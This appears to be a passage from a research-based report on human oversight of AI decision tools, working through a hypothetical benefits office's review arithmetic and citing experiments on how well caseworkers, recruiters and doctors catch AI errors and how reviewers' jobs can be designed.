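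The condition assumes only two possible outcomes, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right outcome. If the tool also calculated how much to pay, a caseworker could spot a wrong amount and replace it with another wrong amount. In that case, the office should count a catch only when the final amount is right. The condition also assumes that all errors are equally serious, which few people in a benefits office would accept.

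### When some errors cost more than others

Let *A* be the cost of an error that review removes and *B* the cost of an error that it adds. Review is then worthwhile if

*e·h·A > (1 − e)·f·B*

In the example, *A* has to be more than about 1.27 times *B*, because caseworkers add 380 errors for every 300 they remove.

Suppose the office considers refusing an eligible household three times as bad as paying an ineligible one. When a caseworker reviews refusals, her correct overrides get eligible households paid, and her mistaken ones result in payments to ineligible households. If her rates are the same as before, reviewing 10,000 refusals prevents 900 units of harm and causes 380. When she reviews payments, her correct overrides stop wrong payments, but her mistaken ones leave eligible households without money. Reviewing 10,000 payments prevents 300 units of harm and causes 1,140.

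The office should therefore concentrate its reviews on refusals and let most payments go ahead without review, much as California requires a clinician to make decisions to deny care but not decisions to approve it. The rates may differ between refusals and payments, so the pilot should measure them separately. The governing board should also decide and publish how much weight each type of error carries, because wrong refusals save the office money and managers may be tempted to treat them as minor.

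Reviewing also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer that checked AI-written drafts against companies' financial statements. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only when the error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, it checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from one to the other near that rate. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but the same calculation applies to them, so even perfect review isn't worth the time if errors are rare and minor enough.

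Darapaneni and colleagues offer a similar model for AI agents, in which an institution should review every action if an unreviewed action does more harm on average than a review costs. But they assume that reviewed actions are harmless, which is risky given the 380 new errors in the benefits office.

### Ability and readiness to override

The office could tell caseworkers to override less often. They would then overturn fewer correct recommendations but also catch fewer errors, so the office needs a way to judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

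Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using *signal detection theory*, which applies to any judgement from imperfect evidence, such as whether a medical test shows disease. The theory separates a reviewer's *sensitivity* from her *response bias*, which a simple accuracy figure combines. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily she reports an error given a certain amount of evidence for one.

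*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity, which in terms of the catch rate and false override rate is

*d′ = z(h) − z(f)*

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. For the caseworkers in the example, *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.75), or 2.0. Someone who overrides at random changes right and wrong recommendations equally often, so their *d′* is zero.

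The caseworkers in the next table all have a sensitivity of about 2.0. They differ only in how much evidence they want before they override.

| Caseworker | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors after reviewing all 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to override | 32% | 0.67% | About 404 |
| As in the example | 60% | 4% | 580 |
| Quick to override | 77% | 10.5% | About 1,110 |

An office that judged caseworkers only by the share of the tool's errors they caught would reward the one who does the most damage. The reluctant caseworker misses two-thirds of the tool's errors but is the only one who brings the total number of errors below 500.

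The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how bad each kind is. If all errors are equally bad, a caseworker should override only when her evidence is at least 19 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right, because right recommendations are 19 times as common. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong payment, the threshold for overriding a refusal falls to about 6. The office can turn these thresholds into instructions so that caseworkers don't have to calculate them. For example, a payslip that contradicts the tool's income figure usually justifies an override, but an impression that the claimant is honest doesn't.

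The office can also use this distinction to decide what to fix. Caseworkers with low sensitivity probably need better information or training. If their sensitivity is good but their threshold is wrong, clearer instructions may be enough. The tool's design can also shift the threshold, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures of accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss this shift.

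Langer and colleagues want to apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. To do that, the office must again first choose a standard of fairness.

### When the work outgrows the reviewers

Even reluctant caseworkers need time to review claims. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 10,000 claims would take 1,667 hours a month, but the office's three reviewers have 360 hours between them. If managers still required a signature on every claim, reviewers would have about two minutes for each.

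A software company was in a similar position. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, output per developer was 2.09 times its level in early 2025. Total volume had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

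The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without commenting.

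A silent approval may be reasonable, since good code doesn't always need a comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues point out that reversals don't capture every defect or show whether the code will be hard to maintain. A software company also has a good chance of noticing when its code breaks, while a benefits office may never hear from someone it wrongly refused. The case comes from a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests that careful review may not keep pace with a growing queue.

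Other software developers report similar pressure. In a survey of 239 people described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that on open-source AI projects, people were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to review AI-written changes than other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for much of it.

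He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer look at. If companies don't decide this, a tired reviewer in effect chooses which cases to skip.

### Reviewing 2,000 claims instead of 10,000

Suppose the benefits office can pick out 2,000 claims that contain 350 of the 500 errors. With the same 60% catch rate and 4% false override rate, its caseworkers correct 210 of these errors and miss 140. They also wrongly override 66 of the 1,650 correct recommendations. Another 150 errors remain among the claims that nobody reviews, so the office makes 356 wrong decisions in total.

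| Policy | Tool's errors left | Errors added by caseworkers | Total errors | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Review everything | 200 | 380 | 580 | 1,667 |
| Review 2,000 claims at random | 440 | 76 | 516 | 333 |
| Review 2,000 selected claims | 290 | 66 | 356 | 333 |

Reviewing 2,000 claims at random would do slightly more harm than good, so the improvement comes from the selection, not from the lighter workload. The selected claims have fewer than five correct recommendations for every wrong one, so caseworkers need less evidence to justify an override. Their usual threshold, which was much too low for the full 10,000 claims, is close to ideal for the selected ones.

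The selected claims may be harder to judge than average, which may lower the catch rate. But even if it fell to 20%, reviewers would still remove slightly more errors than they added.

The law may limit this approach. In the EU, the office can let the tool refuse any of the other 8,000 claims by itself only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Otherwise, the office has to send every proposed refusal to a caseworker with enough time to consider it, which may mean hiring more caseworkers.

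### How to select the claims

The easiest method is to use the tool's confidence score and send the least certain recommendations to caseworkers. This works if most of the tool's errors are among those claims, but it misses errors made with high confidence. For example, the tool may refuse the freelance musician's claim with 98% confidence, and no caseworker will see it. If only 100 of the 500 errors are among the selected claims, the office does no better than it would by selecting claims at random. At least 125 of the errors must be among them for the office to break even.

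*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, warns against assuming that a system will hand over unusual cases to people. A system may fail to detect that a case is beyond its abilities, and even one that registers high uncertainty may carry on if nobody has built in a way to pass the case to a human. The office therefore needs rules that don't depend on the system's confidence. It could send a claim to a caseworker whenever the bank statements conflict with the declared income or the claimant belongs to a group that did badly in the pilot.

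Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated several ways to choose cases for review in the main US food benefits programme. From October 2027, states must pay part of the cost of benefits if their overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of the total. One method uses past errors to rank cases by risk. Another uses a language model to compare the documents in each file with what the caseworker entered and flag discrepancies. A combined method puts the flagged cases first, starting with the riskiest, followed by the unflagged ones.

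The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%. AI flags alone brought 19 below that level, risk ranking alone 25, and the combination 26. Where both risk ranking alone and the combination succeeded, risk ranking typically took about seven times as much reviewer time as the combination. Flags alone did worse partly because they can't reveal information missing from the file, such as income from a job the claimant never mentioned. A risk model can still rank that household highly, although a reviewer may not find the missing income either.

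The results depend heavily on assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time. The combination remained cheaper in most places when he varied these figures. But every version assumes that reviewers either correct an error or change nothing. If reviewers wrongly override even a small share of correct decisions, a long search through low-risk cases could start to add errors, as it does in the benefits office.

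### A random sample of the rest

Reviewing the 2,000 selected claims takes 333 hours, which leaves the three reviewers 27 hours. In that time they can check 160 of the 8,000 unselected claims, drawn at random by a computer. The sample has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of the 150 errors among the 8,000, and on average will contain three. Because the draw doesn't depend on the tool's confidence, it is as likely to include the musician's refusal as any other unselected claim.

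Reviewers may miss an error that is in the sample. If they have a 60% chance of catching each error, the chance that they catch at least one falls to about 84%. They will also object to about six correct recommendations, so most of their objections will be mistaken. A second person should therefore confirm each objection before the office changes the decision, because otherwise the review would add more errors than it removed.

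One month's sample can reveal a serious problem, but it gives only a rough idea of the error rate. If the office finds three errors in 160 claims, the true number among the 8,000 could plausibly be from about 30 to 430. After six months at the same rate, it would have found 18 errors in 960 claims, which narrows the range to roughly 90 to 240 a month, provided the tool and the claims haven't changed. If the error rate is higher than expected, the office should look at what the missed errors have in common and change its selection rules.

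US states already check a random sample of food benefit cases every month. As Chohlas-Wood describes, auditors interview the household again and collect new information, so they can find errors that the case file doesn't show. Each audit takes much longer than ten minutes, but the small sample makes this practical. The sample covers only households that receive benefits, so a benefits office that copies the method should also sample people it has refused.

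## How well people catch AI errors in experiments

The benefits office assumed in its calculations that caseworkers catch 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly override 4% of its correct recommendations. Like the office's pilot, most experiments compare people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. Experiments rarely start from the two rates the office assumed.

### People with AI against the better of the two

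*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured performance in different ways, so the paper converts each result to *Hedges' g*. This is the difference between two groups' average results, divided by how much results typically vary within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

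On average, people using AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average covers two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as caseworkers do in the benefits office.

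Combining people and AI made results worse on tasks that involved choosing between set options, such as "pay" or "refuse" (g = −0.27). Results were better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference. An office that pays extra for a tool with explanations shouldn't assume the explanations will help its caseworkers catch more errors.

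### Hotel reviews and birds

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. Two of the tasks had very different results.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

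These figures also give minimums for the catch rate and the false override rate. Out of 100 bird pictures, the AI got 27 wrong, and people using it got 10 wrong. They must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, so the catch rate was at least 63%, and higher if they also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27 to 31, so people must have changed at least 4 of the 73 correct answers to wrong ones. The false override rate was therefore at least 5.5%, and higher if they caught any errors.

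The rates invented for the benefits office are therefore plausible, but the office would need evidence to know whether its caseworkers are more like the bird-watchers or the people reading hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who correctly judges whether a review is fake 55% of the time does little better than chance, so her disagreement with the AI is weak evidence that the AI is wrong.

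That explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in how much of the evidence needed to check the answer is available. Anyone who doubts the AI's answer about a bird can look at the beak in the picture again, whereas a hotel review doesn't show whether its author stayed at the hotel. In the benefits office, staff can catch a misread payslip by rereading it, but a written statement may not show whether someone had a good reason to quit a job.

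### Newer experiments with generative AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and all of them predate today's models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a self-updating version of the analysis that covers only generative AI. AI agents find the papers and extract the results. The October 2026 edition covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

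The pattern is the same with generative AI. People using it did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is lower than the 2024 figure of −0.23, but the margins of error overlap and the studies are different, so it doesn't show that people have become worse at using AI. It is evidence against the hope that AI that can discuss its answers in plain language would solve the problem by itself.

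An encouraging result from 2024 was that people and AI together clearly outperformed either alone when the person was the stronger of the two. That result looks less secure after newer experiments, in which people using AI beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. An institution with expert staff shouldn't assume that adding a weaker AI will improve their performance.

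Two other findings are more hopeful. Teams of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, and people gained more from AI that explained its answers. The second finding differs from the 2024 analysis, perhaps because a language model's explanation can be more useful than a list of weighted factors. But Vaccaro and colleagues describe these comparisons as exploratory. Experimenters who divided up the work may also have chosen tasks that were easy to divide.

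The 2026 figures have weaknesses too. Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a test of the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether people improved on it. The analysis mixes accuracy with other outcomes, such as speed and creative quality, so its averages don't measure how well people catch errors. The AI agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those that institutions can buy in December 2026.

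### Recruiters and lenders with a biased AI

Institutions also expect reviewers to stop an AI from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, about half in Italy and half in Germany. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used real applicants, predictions and money.

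The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. They also decided how much to give back to a lender whose 100 points had grown to 300, which represented repaying a loan. On average, they got 61 sums right and repaid 108 points.

The researchers then used these results to train AI models to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered accuracy from about 91% to about 85%.

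Finally, each professional chose between two applicants, twelve times. One group had no AI, one had the fair AI and one had the discriminatory AI. The professionals saw the same characteristics as the AI, and those with an AI also saw its grade for each characteristic and its overall grade. They earned more if the applicant they chose added up more sums or repaid more of the loan. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned the group with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which is a clearer warning than most overseers get at work.

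The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, although the researchers had predicted that they would be. A summary by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) reports this result as striking. The professionals mostly ignored both AIs, so the result does not show that recruiters obediently follow a biased one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

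They paid for this. The table shows how well the chosen applicants performed, and how well the AI's preferred applicants would have performed.

| | Average loan repayment (points) | Average correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109 | 59 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107 | 60 |
| Always following the fair AI | 115 | 61 |
| Professionals with the discriminatory AI | 110 | 60 |
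| Always following the discriminatory AI | 120 | 65 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and having the AI didn't help them. A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the problem was *algorithm aversion* rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* cites similar evidence from a 2024 paper by Gaube and colleagues, which found that relying too little on AI in medical imaging did more harm than relying on it too much.

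The table also shows that the discriminatory AI was more profitable to follow, so a professional's interest in earning more conflicted with any concern for fairness. Real lenders can face the same conflict, and a reviewer whose bonus depends on repayments is a doubtful safeguard against a model that raises repayments by discriminating.

### Who got chosen

The AI had little influence, but enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory AI, it became a preference for men, according to the study's summary. In the detailed results, however, the AI's grades for gender had only a marginal effect on choices overall, and the reversal was clearest among male professionals.

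The discriminatory AI also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italians. That makes sense, because an AI that ignores nationality doesn't stop the person making the final choice from preferring their compatriots.

Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, with or without an AI. So the professionals overrode the AI partly to get the kinds of applicant they already preferred. An institution that checks only its software for bias would miss this.

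Gaudeul and colleagues also tested whether even a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate. Suppose a recruiter prefers men and hires the man unless the woman would score at least 2 points higher at the job. The woman would score 7 and the man 6. With a perfectly accurate AI, the recruiter learns that she is only 1 point better, so he hires the man. Without it he has to guess, and if he guesses 8 for the woman and 5 for the man, he hires the woman. The experiment found no clear sign of this effect, as the professionals' preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI.

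Despite the warning, the professionals given the discriminatory AI rated it as no less fair than the others rated the fair one. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they hadn't. A benefits office therefore can't learn from its caseworkers' own accounts whether they rely on the tool.

### What employers want

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards and held workshops with 7 of them. Many said they would put their employer's instructions and interests first, even where these led to biased choices. One finance professional asked whose perspective the AI was supposed to take, and said that a bank "is there to make money, not to help people". Others said company policy would determine whether they favoured certain applicants. Most didn't know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination,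 especially by AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers go along with an AI's discrimination when it fits the norms and aims of their organisation. This could well be true, but the evidence is much weaker than for the rest of the study. It comes from a few volunteers describing what they do or would do. The experiment didn't compare people whose boss wanted fairness with people whose boss wanted profit, so it can't show how much employers' norms changed anyone's choices.

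If the conclusion is right, a caseworker at the benefits office who hears every week that spending is too high will probably find the tool's refusals convincing, even if no manager tells her to approve them. The interviewed professionals also said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Without either, they had little to guide them except their instincts and their employer's wishes.

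Another limit of the experiment is that adding up numbers is much simpler than most jobs, and a recruiter who is good at hiring accountants may not be able to tell who will be quick at sums. That might explain why the professionals did no better than chance. The interviewed professionals found the set-up relevant to their work but objected to the choice of characteristics and to how the AI presented its advice. The study is therefore weak evidence about how accurate recruiters are, but better evidence that telling people about a bias doesn't make them resist it.

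### Reviewers who trust what they already believe

In a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, evaluators relied less on a gender-biased AI only if they were aware of gender stereotypes in society. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that their AI used gender, but knowing this may not be the same as recognising a stereotype when it affects a particular applicant.

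Professional experience can help or hurt. Staff at the child welfare agency that Green mentioned overrode many of an algorithm's errors, which shows that people can do this in real work as well as in experiments with bird pictures. But in a 2023 study by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, police officers tended to follow AI advice when it matched their own professional intuition.

An officer who accepts the AI's advice only when she already agrees with it will make much the same decisions as she would have made without it. This may be sensible if she has good intuition, but she will reject the advice that could have corrected her mistakes and miss any mistakes she shares with the AI. For example, if the tool flags a freelance musician's income as suspicious and the caseworker also finds it suspicious, she will take the tool's recommendation as confirmation.

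### An AI that is better than the doctors

In many experiments the AI was only somewhat better than people, but the gap can be much larger. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. The Korean news article *의사보다 낫네* (Park, 2026) explains that several AI "doctors" each suggest a diagnosis, then debate and check one another's suggestions. The system also weighs what each further test would reveal against its cost.

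The very hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system got 83% of them right, and generalist physicians who could use reference materials got 36%. Park reports that physicians without reference materials got 22% right. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) correctly reports that the AI was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. But a hospital would normally give such cases to a specialist or a team, as the technology site TechCrunch pointed out, so the physicians were at a disadvantage. The study was also a simulation. It did not establish whether patients would be better off, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on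 Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

For human oversight, the study's most important limit is that it compared the AI with doctors working without it, and did not test doctors overseeing it. It therefore gives neither a catch rate nor a false override rate, and readers can't derive them from the 83% and the 36%, because checking a diagnosis is a different task from finding one. A doctor might never think of a rare disease, yet see at once that a blood test rules it out. She might also be convinced by a fluent argument for the wrong disease.

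On these figures, the doctor could add far more errors than she fixes by overriding the AI whenever she disagrees. In 100 cases like the hard ones, the AI would get 17 wrong. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she would correct about 6 of those errors but add about 53 new ones among the 83 cases the AI got right.

### Why accuracy doesn't make errors visible

A very accurate AI is not necessarily easy to oversee, even though it makes few errors, because its average accuracy doesn't show where those errors are or what they look like. In-Mind gives the example of a fictional tool, DocBot, which diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors manage 80%. The example raises the question of how often those doctors could tell DocBot's right answers from its wrong ones.

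The two percentages aren't enough to answer this. Out of 1,000 patients, DocBot gets 100 wrong and the doctors get 200 wrong, but these could be mostly the same patients or entirely different ones.

| How the mistakes overlap | DocBot wrong, doctors right | DocBot right, doctors wrong | Most that perfect oversight could get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never the same patients | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
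| Unrelated | 80 | 180 | 980 |
| Doctors wrong whenever DocBot is | 0 | 100 | 900 |

In the last row, doctors can't correct any of DocBot's errors using their own diagnoses. In the first row, they could in theory correct all of them, but they would have to pick out the 100 patients they are right about from the 300 on whom they and DocBot disagree. DocBot is right about the other 200. Doctors' confidence won't help much with this unless they are more confident when they are right.

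The overlap may also get worse as an AI improves. Developers are likely to notice and fix the obvious failures first, such as a misplaced decimal point on a payslip. The remaining errors tend to occur in cases that are difficult for everyone, or to look just like correct answers. In-Mind cites research suggesting that people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones as AI systems become more advanced. A more accurate AI also produces more correct answers that a reviewer could wrongly change, as the error condition for the benefits office showed.

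People can still catch some of an advanced AI's errors, because a wrong answer can be easy to check even if a right one is hard to find. If a tool reports that a claimant earned €2,400 in March, any caseworker can compare this with the payslip. Institutions should therefore ask what evidence a reviewer could use to show that a particular output is wrong, which matters much more than whether she is cleverer than the AI.

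### What a less accurate reviewer can still add

The best reason to keep a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI is that she may have information the AI lacks. Microsoft's AI worked on simulated cases, but in a real hospital a nurse may have put someone else's test results in the file, or a patient may be too embarrassed to mention a symptom. A doctor who talks to the patient can discover these problems even if she would never have found the diagnosis herself. A caseworker can phone the musician and learn that her one good month was payment for a whole year's work. Reviewers lose this advantage if they have only the information given to the AI, as the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

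An AI can also be better than people on average but worse for some groups. If a tool beats caseworkers on most claims but does badly on freelancers' claims, caseworkers can decide those claims while the tool makes recommendations on the rest. This is a simple way to divide the work, and dividing the work was associated with better results in the newer experiments. The office needs test results for each group to do this, because an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show the problem.

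Other reasons to keep a doctor involved, such as explaining a diagnosis or hearing an objection, don't depend on her being more accurate than the AI. But as In-Mind points out, patients may assume that a doctor can explain DocBot's results even when she understands the results no better than they do, or that she can change its decisions even when she has no authority to.

A hospital could exploit people's trust in human involvement by putting a doctor's name on every AI diagnosis, which would not make the diagnoses more accurate. If the doctor's job is to explain results and hear objections, the hospital should tell patients so, and not let them believe she has checked the diagnosis and would have caught a mistake.

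## Setting up the reviewer's job

The job an office gives a caseworker partly determines how many of the tool's errors she catches. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can reliably reduce the risks of an AI system only if she meets four conditions. She needs *epistemic access*, meaning she knows enough to notice a problem and see what would fix it. She needs *causal power*, meaning she can do something that would change the outcome. She needs the *self-control* to choose that action and carry it out, which an exhausted or bored person may lack. She also needs *fitting intentions*, meaning she wants to prevent the harm.

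Sterz and colleagues derived these conditions from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility rather than from experiments. They hold that anyone who meets the first three is morally responsible for the outcome. This fits the rule that authority and responsibility should go together.

Melanie Fink arrives at a similar list in her analysis of Article 14 of the AI Act. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), she groups the Article's requirements under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment.

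### What the screen shows

The caseworker should see the claimant's documents next to the tool's recommendation on the same screen. The screen should also show any weakness that testing found in the tool for this kind of claim, such as trouble with irregular income.

Highlighting the important parts of a file can lead reviewers to overlook problems elsewhere in it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten specialists read breast scans with and without AI prompts. When they worked alone, they typically found 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed, but only 39% when they could see its prompts. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be smaller in practice. Still, a caseworker whose screen highlights one payslip may well look less carefully at the other pages.

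The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, argues in its 2025 paper that explanations don't reliably improve oversight, though people commonly assume they do. In a study of 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations made their choices less accurate. The EDPS also cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance, so the evidence is mixed.

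Explanations may help most when checking them is quicker than redoing the work. Sánchez suggests that AI helps doctors spot growths in the bowel partly because they can quickly look again at the place it marks. In a trial with 50 doctors, by contrast, access to the language model GPT-4 hardly changed their scores on complex written cases (76% with it, 74% without), although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why, and the model is now old. For the benefits office, "income of €2,400, March payslip, page 2" is probably a better explanation than a fluent paragraph about why the claimant seems ineligible. The provider would have to build these links to the documents, so the office should ask for them before signing the contract.

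The evidence for showing uncertainty is also weak. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. Sterz and colleagues describe a more promising method, in which a person chooses from a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. This improved accuracy on some tasks, but when the only answers are "pay" and "refuse", a set containing both only shows that the tool's result is inconclusive. The office could instead show how often similar recommendations have been wrong. This would require re-examining enough past claims to get a reliable figure, and repeating the work after every major update.

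### Judging the claim first

Experience offers limited protection against bad advice. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so the study shows that experts can be misled but doesn't measure how often this happens in a hospital.

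One remedy is to hide the tool's recommendation until the caseworker has read the file and recorded "pay" or "refuse" with her main reason. If her decision differs from the recommendation, she looks at the file again. Sterz and colleagues explain that people who see a system's output first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. They cite research in which making people think before deciding partly countered this effect, though people then liked the system less.

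Having caseworkers record a judgement before they see the tool's advice is less certain to improve the final decisions. A caseworker who has committed herself to an answer may defend it and reject the tool's good advice along with the bad. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly ignored good advice even without committing themselves first. The office should therefore test both orders in its pilot. If recording a judgement adds a minute to each of the 2,160 claims that caseworkers review each month, it would take 36 hours a month.

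### Training on the tool's mistakes

Among the measures they list, Sterz and colleagues expect only training to help with all four conditions. Institutions often skip it. The EDPS describes police officers and judges in Spain's Basque Country who used a tool that scores the risk of severe partner violence, reportedly often without enough training to interpret the scores.

A general course on AI may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues wanted to recommend ways to train doctors to work with AI, but knew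 of no study that had tested any.

Some evidence supports a more specific kind of training, in which reviewers experience the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which people trained this way showed less automation bias. The benefits office can use the wrong recommendations from its pilot, but it should mix them with correct ones, since a trainee who sees only errors may learn to override more often. A half-day session for each new reviewer, repeated when an update changes the tool's weaknesses, would be fairly cheap.

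### Power to override

Poland's public employment service shows that reviewers can have formal authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to do so. From 2014 to 2019 the service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but according to the EDPS, they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

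A caseworker should be able to override a recommendation without a manager's permission, and overriding it should take the same number of clicks as accepting it. She also needs the power to send a whole group of claims to manual processing.

The office needs a record of why the caseworker overrode the tool, but Sterz and colleagues warn that people may leave an error alone if correcting it means filing a report. The simplest solution is to require a one-sentence reason for every decision, whether she agrees with the tool or not. Sánchez supports similar advice for doctors, who should be able to give a reason for accepting a recommendation besides the fact that the AI made it. At twenty seconds per claim, this would take 12 hours a month, or no extra time if the caseworker already records her reason before seeing the recommendation.

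Letting caseworkers override without permission can lead to bad overrides, as the earlier calculations show, but requiring permission discourages good ones too. The office can instead check a sample afterwards and tell caseworkers when they override too readily. A colleague already has to confirm any override in the random sample, and should also confirm any that would turn a payment into a refusal, because a mistake could leave a household without money.

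### Time and attention

The design of a job can make self-control nearly impossible. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that investigators also criticised Uber for not doing enough to ensure that the driver paid attention.

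People also become careless when their checks rarely find anything. This is another reason to select claims for review. Errors are more than three times as common among the selected claims as among all 10,000, so a caseworker finds one every hour or so.

The office should treat ten minutes per claim as an average, so that she can spend two minutes on a simple file and thirty on a difficult one. It should also limit how long she reviews before changing tasks. None of the research establishes a safe number of hours, but suppose the office chooses four a day. Five caseworkers would then supply 400 hours a month, enough for the 360 hours of review and the 36 hours for recording judgements first. The office would have to train five people instead of three, but they could spend the rest of the day on claims that the tool isn't allowed to handle.

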